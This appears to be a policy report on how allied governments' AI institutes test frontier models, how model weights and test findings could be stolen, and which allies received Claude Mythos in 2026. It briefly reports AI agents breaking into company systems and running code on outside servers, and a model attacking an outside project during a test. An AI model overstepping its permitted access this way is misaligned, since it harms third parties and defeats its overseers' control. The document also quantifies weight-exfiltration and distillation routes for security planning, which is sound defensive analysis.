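The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. Its members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that the change was meant to reflect a "re-focus" of the network's priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their own names.

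The UK became the network's coordinator at the same meeting and still holds the role. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says Britain will help shape members' work on rigorous measurement. It does not mention the coordinator having any power over the models members test or the agreements they sign with companies. The announcement still lists all ten founding members, including the United States.

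The new name is a fairly good description of what members had been doing. They have since published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation, and continued that work when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

### Should access pass through the network?

A developer could in principle give the network access to an unreleased model once, instead of negotiating with each government. Just before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) sensibly proposed that the network's work in general should concentrate on urgent problems that suit the institutes' skills and on which they can achieve more together than separately.

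The simplest argument for sharing access is that it would reduce the cost of testing. One round of tests with one set of questions would address much of Nick Clegg's complaint about having to satisfy every jurisdiction separately. But a company that wants to deal mainly with the American institute, as Meta did, can already do so.

Some evidence supports the argument from languages and expertise. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, argued in December 2025 that evaluation has to be global because AI systems are used all over the world. A team working only in English would not have found the Kiswahili answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. However, the institutes found those answers in models already available to the public. Access before release would have let the developer fix the fault before anyone could exploit it. That is worth having, but the differences between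 languages were modest, and in the agent exercise they followed no consistent pattern.

Smaller states would also gain a say in what testers look for. Kenya has no frontier developer and little leverage over an American one, yet its fraud tasks became part of a test that nine members used. It is much less clear whether Kenya would gain any influence over a company's release decision, since even Britain has none.

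The objections are clearer from what governments and companies do than from published arguments. Developers have given institutes access one at a time, under separate agreements, and governments that want to cooperate more closely often do so in pairs, as the UK and Canada did when they renewed their partnership. Security is one likely reason. As an illustration, if each institute had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak among ten institutes would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. In reality the institutes' defences will differ, and a competent spy would try the weakest first.

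A developer can learn almost nothing about the risk of leaks from the joint exercises. They show that nine governments can agree on a test and run it together, but the models were public and a leaked transcript would have harmed nobody, so no member had to prove that it could keep a secret. The division of work suggests some differences in capacity, since Singapore ran most of the language tests and only three members ran the hacking tests, although the institutes may have divided the work that way for convenience.

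Trust in the members also varies, for reasons that better security would not fix. They have different laws on official secrecy and different relations with Washington, and the EU has a regulator's powers. A company might accept one member's promise to use test results only for safety research but doubt another's. If every member had to be acceptable to every developer and to the US government, all of them would be limited to the access that the least trusted member could get.

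The language exercise suggests a way to avoid part of this problem. One institute could hold the access and run the tests, while the others supplied the prompts and marked the answers in their own languages, much as they did for Singapore. Only one government would then need a connection to the developer's servers. The developer would still have to let the host institute share the model's answers, and the markers would learn something about what an unreleased model can do. Many developers could probably accept this for tests on fraud in Telugu. The host would probably have to keep the answers to itself in tests on biological weapons, where AISI did not publish its findings even after the models were on sale.

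## What foreign testing could expose, and how the exposure is limited

A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights is very valuable because the model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, noted that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Security work on AI has therefore concentrated on the weights. But a foreign institute could also lose its login details, its records of what the model wrote, or its notes on how to get past the safeguards, some of which would fit on a single page.

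### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. Attackers had already used most of these methods against real organisations. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described the security that would probably stop each class.

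| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few central copies; staff reach the weights only through copy-resistant software; a cap on queries per login; two independent layers of defence |
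| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; weights protected even while in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret material; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A claim that a company has reached SL4 is therefore harder to interpret than a claim of SL2.

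RAND advised developers on their own systems and said little about how to admit outside testers safely. One of its SL4 measures, "preventing third-party access", would keep testers away from the weights altogether if read strictly.

Later work filled some of the gaps. A RAND follow-up set out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model. These are harder to contain than weights because they sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, sets requirements for data centres that aim for the top level. In the same month, Hurel and colleagues at RUSI mapped the risks that different kinds of access for outside testers create.

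### How secure the developers are now

Developers do not publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. At that level a company can probably stop criminals and disgruntled employees, but not a capable state. The essay says Anthropic has taken some steps towards SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave. However, Anthropic enforces that limit in its network, while SL4 requires it to be built into the hardware.

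The companies' written policies don't fully explain how exposure is limited. Google DeepMind's framework refers to levels 2 to 4 but does not specify the measures for reaching them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The company explains that it expects the measures to change substantially.

Recent incidents suggest that the developer can be the weak point. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor, on the day the model's limited release began. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the company's systems, reached hundreds of stored secrets, and run code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

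*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* defends SL3 as about the right level of security for an earlier generation of models, on the grounds that criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It argues that real assurance would require SL5, but that a careful company should not adopt SL5 alone because less careful rivals would overtake it. The case for stopping at SL3 is weaker now that models can do serious hacking, which gives states more reason to steal them.

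The risk of allied access should be judged against the developers' own security. A hostile state could try to steal the weights directly from a developer, and would have a fair chance of success if the developer's security were at SL3. Foreign testing adds to the danger only if it opens an easier route to the weights or exposes something new.

### Four ways to let an ally test

How much an ally's testing adds depends mainly on where the model runs and who can touch it.

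| Arrangement | What a thief could take | From whom | Whose security sets the weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries from abroad | Login details, the model's answers, test findings | The institute | The ally's, but the developer's country's for the weights |
| Foreign staff at the developer's site | Know-how and findings; weights only if internal controls fail | The visiting staff | The ally's vetting, then the developer's internal controls |
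| Sealed environment under joint control | Approved outputs; keys or weights if the seal fails | Whoever runs or made the machines | The country where the machines stand, unless the hardware itself is flawed |
| Copy of the weights held abroad | The whole model, permanently | The institute or its data centre | Whichever country's is weaker |

With **hosted queries**, the institute tests a model that stays on the developer's servers. OpenAI says in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it uses this arrangement to keep control of its weights. A thief who breaks into the institute can read its records and use its login until the developer notices, but must still break into the developer's servers to copy the weights.

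The ally takes a risk too, because its questions go to those servers. A question that draws on secret knowledge of how chemical attacks fail would reveal some of that knowledge to a foreign company, and perhaps to that company's government. Keeping the institute's files on a classified network doesn't remove this risk, because a question has to leave that network to reach a hosted model.

**Staff on site.** The developer can insist that visitors use its machines, work in supervised rooms and leave with only approved notes. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use escorts, document-review rooms and personnel screening. Visitors will still remember what they learn, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. The same risk applies to an institute that tests every leading company's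 models. Foreign staff in California would also lose access to much of the secret material that makes a government's testing valuable, unless their government arranged a secure place to use it.

In a **sealed environment**, the developer supplies the model in encrypted form, and a special processor decrypts it only within protected hardware, where the people running the machine cannot read it. Before the developer releases the key, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, and the developer checks that this is the program both sides approved. That program runs the agreed tests and releases only the agreed results. The same design can hide the ally's questions from the developer, which makes it attractive for classified work.

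RAND's experts favoured this technology, called confidential computing, more strongly than any other next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought that such privacy-preserving tools needed to become more efficient for large computations. The protection can also fail, because secret keys sometimes leak through electrical signals. RAND cites researchers who recovered keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. A typical key is only 256 bits long, and a thief who has both the key and the encrypted file can decrypt the whole model.

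An ally with its own copy of the model could run any test it wanted, for as long as it liked, without being observed. But a large model can fit on a portable drive, and RAND's list of 38 routes to theft includes extra copies with weaker protection. Even if the ally guards its copy better than the developer does, a thief could target either one, so a second copy can only add to the risk. Few tests would justify that added risk, since hosted access can include some white-box tools.

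### Could a tester copy the weights through the answers?

Under hosted access, the tester receives only the model's answers. In theory, a thief could extract the weights through those answers, either by breaking into the server and hiding pieces of the weights in its responses or by working backwards from a large number of ordinary answers. The amount of information the answers can carry limits both methods.

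Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, or eight bits. The weights then come to 8 × 10^12 bits, which is one terabyte. Suppose also that the tester receives 10 million tokens a day and the model picks each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000. One token can then carry at most 17 bits, because 2^17 is 131,072. The time needed to copy the weights is at least:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ (10^7 tokens a day × 17 bits) ≈ 47,000 days ≈ 129 years

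In 20 days of testing, the tester would receive no more than about 0.04 per cent of the weights.

A real theft would be slower. To reach 17 bits per token, the thief would have to replace every answer with gibberish, and the tester would notice at once. Text that still looked normal could hide much less. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to reduce that amount further. A model's answers can vary slightly between runs without any tampering, and the method estimates how likely each token is under that variation. A thief who wants to avoid detection has to stay within it, which leaves little room for hidden data. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues work on such checks.

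The figure of 129 years depends on the assumptions. If the thief accepts a rougher copy with four bits per parameter, the time falls to about 64 years. If the tester receives a billion tokens a day, which is conceivable for large tests with many AI agents, a full copy would take about 15 months. A developer should therefore set a daily token limit rather than rely on the tester to keep its usage low.

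RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and would obstruct legitimate users. Obstruction is much less of a concern for an institute than for a product on public sale, because an institute can estimate in advance how much text its tests will need. If a company sent its customers a trillion tokens a day, about 11 hours of those answers could in principle carry as many bits as the model's weights. A foreign institute would receive a tiny share of that traffic.

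### What a thief could take sooner

The calculation covers copying the weights through plain text, and a thief may have easier ways to profit from access.

A rival can train its own model to imitate another model's answers. This method, called distillation, does not require the weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models, according to Hurel and colleagues. In 20 days the tester in the example would collect 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. That is far too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but a rival could use it to improve a model it already has. If the developer releases the model a few weeks later, the rival could buy similar answers then, so stealing them would give it only a head start. The loss is more serious if the developer never releases the model, or if the answers come from a version without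 safeguards.

Some outputs are also more useful than others for training another model. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported on a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. Xint, which found the flaw, said the flaw had let researchers move one model's reasoning to another, potentially making distillation cheaper. Institutes often ask to see a model's reasoning because it helps them understand failures, so stolen test records might contain a lot of it.

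Token probabilities, which testers get at AL2, greatly increase how much information leaves the server. If the interface returns the probabilities of 20 possible tokens at each step, each as a 32-bit number, a step can carry 657 bits instead of 17, not counting the names of the alternatives. The minimum time then falls from 129 years to a little over three. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers could also use the probabilities to learn a model's size and parts of its design. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary access, though its experts' views on extracting a whole model this way ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. A developer can reduce the risk by rounding the probabilities or returning them only for the tests that need them.

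A thief with a stolen login can use a model without extracting anything. The group that reached Mythos Preview in April gained the use of a powerful hacking model, which may be all an attacker wants. A login to a version with its safeguards off would be even more useful to an attacker, though the developer can cancel the login as soon as it detects the theft.

A leak of test findings is harder to undo. In 2025, AISI listed weaknesses in the biological safeguards of an OpenAI product that was already on public sale. Anyone who stole the list before OpenAI fixed them could have used it to get around those safeguards. Limiting how many tokens could leave the server would not have helped, because a working method may take only a few hundred words to describe.

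### Which access creates which risk

Hurel and colleagues offer the fullest public account of these dangers. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, governments and civil society, and had participants and other specialists review their drafts. Google, which supported the project, has an interest as a developer in how dangerous outside access appears. But there is little sign that its support tilted the conclusions in its favour, because the report makes developers responsible for every technical control and recommends that security concerns not block important safety tests.

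They sort the risks into seven categories.

| Risk | What happens | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or distils the model | Sealed environments, session logs, rules for storing and destroying records |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the agreed test, review of query patterns |
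| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, perhaps by planting a hidden flaw | No separate entry; isolated fine-tuning, listed under safety bypass, would help |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | Time limits on attack testing, agreed rules for reporting weaknesses |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Tools that block data from leaving, staff training, a duty to report incidents |
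| Credential compromise | A thief uses a tester's login | Hardware security keys, alerts for unusual use, a security check before access |
| Access persistence | A login still works after the test has ended | Automatic expiry, a checklist for closing accounts |

An eighth heading, weaponisation, covers possible consequences, such as using the model in a cyberattack. The developer and the tester share responsibility for nearly all the controls that depend on procedures or contracts. The missing entry for manipulation matters because Hurel and colleagues rate the power to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access.

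They then rate how much each kind of access would contribute to each risk. High (H) means the access is a main route to the harm, medium (M) means it contributes significantly, and low (L) means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the risk does not apply.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Weaponisation | Accident | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
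| The model's answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Internals, read only | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
| Internals, with power to change them | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Settings and standing instructions | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Test data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
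| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how often attacks happen or how much damage they do. For example, access to a model's answers is rated high for safety bypass, but developers often want testers to find ways past the safeguards.

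The ratings still help in negotiating allied access. Querying a model is rated a medium risk for theft, mainly because of distillation, which fits the calculation above. Test data and results are rated a high risk for accidental exposure. An institute may have to share its results with other departments or governments, and each new recipient could leak them. A developer that worries only about the weights could agree to a very secure connection for testing but overlook the security of the email used to send the findings.

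### When the tester is a state

The RUSI report covers private testing companies and independent researchers, not government institutes. Many of its controls, such as hardware security keys for logins and expiry dates on accounts, would work for government institutes too. But a government has stronger defences than most private testers, and interests that they do not share.

An allied government can investigate its staff's backgrounds in detail, prosecute them for leaking secrets and keep findings on networks with no connection to the internet. RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. An ally might therefore protect findings better than the company that made the model.

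But those defences have often failed. RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. It also cites hackers based in China who used a subcontractor's stolen login to break into the US government's personnel office, affecting tens of millions of security-clearance records. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated made unintended connections about 300 times a year. A developer should therefore ask how an institute handles its records and logins, rather than treat a clearance as proof of security.

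An institute is also an unusually attractive target for spies. A private tester may know the weaknesses of one or two companies' models, while Britain's AISI has tested models from most of the leading developers. A spy who obtained its files could learn how to bypass several companies' safeguards, and might also learn which weapons questions the British government considers most important. The institute can limit the damage by keeping each company's results separate and deleting transcripts it no longer needs, though deletion makes old results harder to check.

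The institute's own government may also be tempted to misuse what it learns. Intelligence agencies look for flaws in other countries' software, and an unreleased model that finds such flaws would be useful to them. An institute might be pressured to share its access, or to delay reporting a weakness that the agencies wanted to exploit. Friendly governments have abused such trust before. RAND recounts how the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to dozens of countries' classified information over decades. There is no public evidence that an institute has misused its access in this way, but a developer has reason to want a written ban on such use.

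Some of RUSI's controls are harder to apply to a state. Hurel and colleagues suggest requiring testers to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, but a government may want to warn its hospitals or consult its allies first. The controls also rely on contracts, which a company would find much harder to enforce against a foreign government than against a small testing firm. In practice, the company's main remedy would be to end access.

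Developers and testers conflict most sharply over logging. A developer needs to monitor a tester's activity to detect a stolen login or attempted distillation, and Hurel and colleagues recommend session logs and reviews of query patterns. But AISI wants its requests left unlogged to keep its test questions out of training, and it has a second reason to object if those questions draw on state secrets. As a partial solution, the developer could record the time, the login and the number of tokens, but not the text. That should catch a thief who suddenly downloads millions of answers, but it would miss one who asked a few carefully chosen questions.

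### Leaks so far

No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen or leaked a frontier model's weights through a government institute. In the closest precedent, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its LLaMA model in February 2023 without restricting what they could do with the files, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing system. By 2024 RAND counted one, or arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The two cases it cited were LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

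Meta's researchers held copies they could pass on, whereas institutes have usually worked through hosted access. The institutes' record is therefore some reassurance about hosted testing but almost no evidence of how well they would guard a copy. A theft might also have remained secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, which did become public, a model attacked an outside software project during a test, but nobody has reported that any weights left the developer's servers.

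## Which allies were given Claude Mythos, April to September 2026

Until April 2026, governments asked for early access mainly to find out how dangerous models were. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, gave them another reason. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a bank or a power company could use it to find flaws in its own systems and repair them before an attacker found them.

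Anthropic kept the model off public sale and gave it to about 50 organisations, most of them American, through Project Glasswing. By early June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company expected many rivals to have equally capable models within six to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Members therefore had at most about a year's head start on repairs that everyone would eventually need.

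Non-members also benefited, because when a member such as Apple or Microsoft repairs its software, every customer who installs the update is safer. But nobody at Microsoft will check code that a contractor wrote for a single Japanese bank, so the bank or its contractor needs access to the model to check it.

### AISI's test and what ministers did with it

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In "capture the flag" exercises, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI had also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, from scouting the network to gaining full control. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete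 them.

The testers told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt. It was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Glasswing members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. At those prices, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, before any discount.

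AISI cautioned that the test network had no staff defending it and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is only weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

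Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly succeed three times in ten. In May AISI tested a newer version, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six could be luck, but completing Cooling Tower at all is better evidence of improvement.

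OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws. In a test on 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157, GPT-5.5 120 and Opus 4.6 only 15, according to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity*. An ally that could not get Mythos therefore had a reasonable substitute if OpenAI was more willing to give access, as it often was.

British ministers used AISI's result within days. On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to business leaders that Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any other model AISI had assessed. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, also cited AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. They asked companies to discuss the threat at board level, obtain a basic security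 certificate and sign up for government warnings of attacks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the finding on to operators of essential services, though it called the model "incrementally" more capable. Jarvis then urged AI companies to help the government build automated cyber defences.

The British government had created its institute to provide this kind of early warning, and it came when some critics were dismissing Anthropic's caution as marketing. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged, however, that they were recommending the same measures as for traditional threats. AISI's access gave ministers good reason for urgency, but it did not let British banks use Mythos to scan their own code.

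### Evaluation and defence

To evaluate a model, a government needs access for a small team, usually for a few weeks, and the team can attack practice systems. The government can then share its judgement of the model with companies that never get access to it.

An organisation that wants to defend itself has to run the model on its real code, and keep running it as the code changes. Its contractors may need access as well. The work produces a list of flaws in live systems, which the organisation has to keep secret until it repairs them. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had become checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

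Using the model for defence also exposes information about the user's systems to the developer. The EU's talks with Anthropic covered how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic keeps data from models of this class for 30 days, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. If that rule applied to a European agency, an American company could hold a record of the agency's security weaknesses for a month.

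Politicians and journalists often did not distinguish between the two kinds of access. The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"* reported that Lee Haemin, a South Korean lawmaker, complained in April that Britain had secured access through AISI while South Korea could not join Glasswing. But AISI's access did not help British banks join Glasswing, and most of Britain also lacked the access South Korea was asking for.

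The word "testing" added to the confusion because it could mean testing the model itself or testing other computer systems. When Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in June that testing was necessary, she meant tests of Japanese systems. When the European Commission said in September that its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was "testing" Mythos 5, it could have meant either. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency is allowed to use the model only for defence. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless treated the testing as an early example of European regulators examining a model under the act.

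The two purposes overlap in practice, because an agency that runs a model on its own systems will learn a good deal about the model. But the terms of access should differ. The White House's objections in April, described below, concerned security and computing capacity, and both apply much more to dozens of companies scanning their code for months than to one team of testers. AISI's ten attempts on The Last Ones, for example, used at most a billion tokens.

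### The record, ally by ally

| Ally | Who received access | When | Model | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AISI | April | Mythos Preview | Evaluation |
| UK | A very small number of banks, mainly British operations of US lenders | By mid-July | Version not stated | Defence |
| Japan | The government and some financial institutions | By 2 June | Mythos Preview | Defence |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | By 2 June | Mythos Preview | Defence |
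| Australia | Government bodies and private companies | Announced 3 June | Mythos Preview | Defence |
| South Korea | Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) and large companies | By 3 June | Mythos Preview | Defence |
| EU | ENISA | Offered around 31 May; testing by 10 September | Mythos 5 | Defence |

Most of these dates fall in the same week because Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Besides the allies in the table, the Financial Times named France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India and NATO, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Anthropic did not publish the list, so it is unclear whether governments or only companies gained access in several of these countries.

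Ten days later, US export controls interrupted the programme. The controls covered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but some early members kept access to the older model. An entry in the table therefore means that an ally received access, but not necessarily that it kept access through the summer.

#### The United Kingdom

AISI was among the first testers outside the United States, but British banks waited much longer. In mid-April, Anthropic executive Pip White said in a Bloomberg interview that the banks would get the model within a week, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic will give UK banks access to its Mythos cybersecurity model* (2026). On 29 May, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said they still did not have it. He said Anthropic was willing, but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still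 lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*).

In July big British lenders still had no date for access. Harriet Rees, the finance ministry's adviser on AI in banking, told Seers that the few banks with access were mainly the British operations of American lenders (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*). Anthropic said it had begun to roll out Mythos 5 abroad and was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Bailey and Rees were better placed to know who had the model than The Next Web, which had written in early June that British financial institutions already had it. That report may have been referring to White's promise or to the American lenders.

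#### Japan

Japan sought access through the US Treasury. On 12 May officials from its three largest banks met the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo, and the American side said it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. Katayama, who also met Bessent that day, later said he had told her that the government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks.

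On 2 June 2026, Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access to Claude Mythos, as Japan and the US Treasury had agreed. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) records that she thanked the American side for keeping its commitment, but declined to name the banks because the contracts were between private companies. The Japanese government was paying nothing towards the contracts. She did not know when work with Mythos would start. Japan already had access to GPT-5.5 and had begun working with it.

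#### South Korea, Canada and Australia

On 11 May the South Korean science ministry invited Anthropic to a meeting with the country's intelligence service, financial regulator, AI Safety Institute and internet security agency, KISA. Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos* gave two reasons why the outcome was uncertain: the White House opposed expanding Glasswing, and the government had no memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. On 3 June the ministry said KISA had secured access, Reuters reported. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly among the companies that joined with it.

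Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Anthropic in April and publicly supported its decision to let defenders use Claude Mythos first. On 2 June he confirmed that the government had access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). He told BetaKit that it would help the country's defenders understand vulnerabilities and protect government services and infrastructure (*Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*).

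Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies in the spring without giving them Claude Mythos. In June the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, welcomed the inclusion of the government and private companies.

Canada, South Korea and Australia belong to the international network of AI institutes, but it was cyber or intelligence agencies that spoke about their access. South Korea's institute attended the May meeting, but the ministry named KISA as the participant. Apart from the American institute, AISI is the only member of the network publicly known to have evaluated Mythos Preview in this period. The June expansion was for organisations with important code to protect, and Anthropic listed safety testers among those it planned to add later.

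#### The European Union

In April Politico asked eight European national cybersecurity authorities and found that only Germany's had spoken to Anthropic, according to heise's *Anthropic*. The German agency's president, Claudia Plattner, said the developers had explained how the model worked but her staff had not been able to test it.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to have access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing. The company declined, citing short notice. At the end of the month Commission officials met the company in San Francisco, and that weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

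The EU then had to set up a secure way to use the model. An ENISA official confirmed at the time that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The export controls came into force before the two sides had settled the terms, and Anthropic withdrew the offer. ENISA therefore probably lost only an offer of access, although The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) counted it among the bodies that lost access.

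On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, five months after Anthropic announced the original model. Neither side disclosed which safeguards were active, and ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI moved much faster. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The Commission is building a secure platform for testing advanced models, which it expects to finish by the end of 2026.

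### What explains the pattern

American objections are the best-documented cause of delay. In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the programme. Officials were worried about security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios reported in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). About five weeks later Anthropic added roughly twice as many organisations, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others. The White House had evidently changed its mind or won acceptable terms, but neither side has said which.

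Bailey and Katayama both support this account. Bailey blamed the process in Washington for a delay, and Katayama credited Washington with ending one. Both had direct contact with the talks, but neither could see how the Americans had reached their decisions.

Allies left out in April were not necessarily distrusted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the US cyber defence agency, CISA, did not have the model either, even though other parts of the US government were using it. With so few places, Anthropic could easily have left out a friendly country that nobody objected to including.

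Britain probably got access first because AISI had the technical capacity and an existing relationship with Anthropic. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and spent much of 2025 trying to break the company's safeguards, so Anthropic knew the staff and had an agreement with them. Officials have not given this as the reason, but no other allied institute had a comparable record. The missing memorandum may have delayed South Korea's access, though only by weeks.

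The case that intelligence ties influenced access is weaker. Katayama said the matter had been difficult for the Americans, partly because of an earlier disclosure about access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but she did not explain further. Intelligence ties may have helped AISI in April, but they can't explain who joined in June. Anthropic admitted Canada and Australia in the same expansion as Japan and South Korea, which are not in the alliance. That expansion reportedly also included India and Switzerland, which have no defence treaty with the United States.

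Anthropic's own criterion fits the June choices better than alliances do. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. It also required new members to meet its security standards. Choosing partners this way would favour countries with large banks, telephone companies and chip makers, whatever their alliances.

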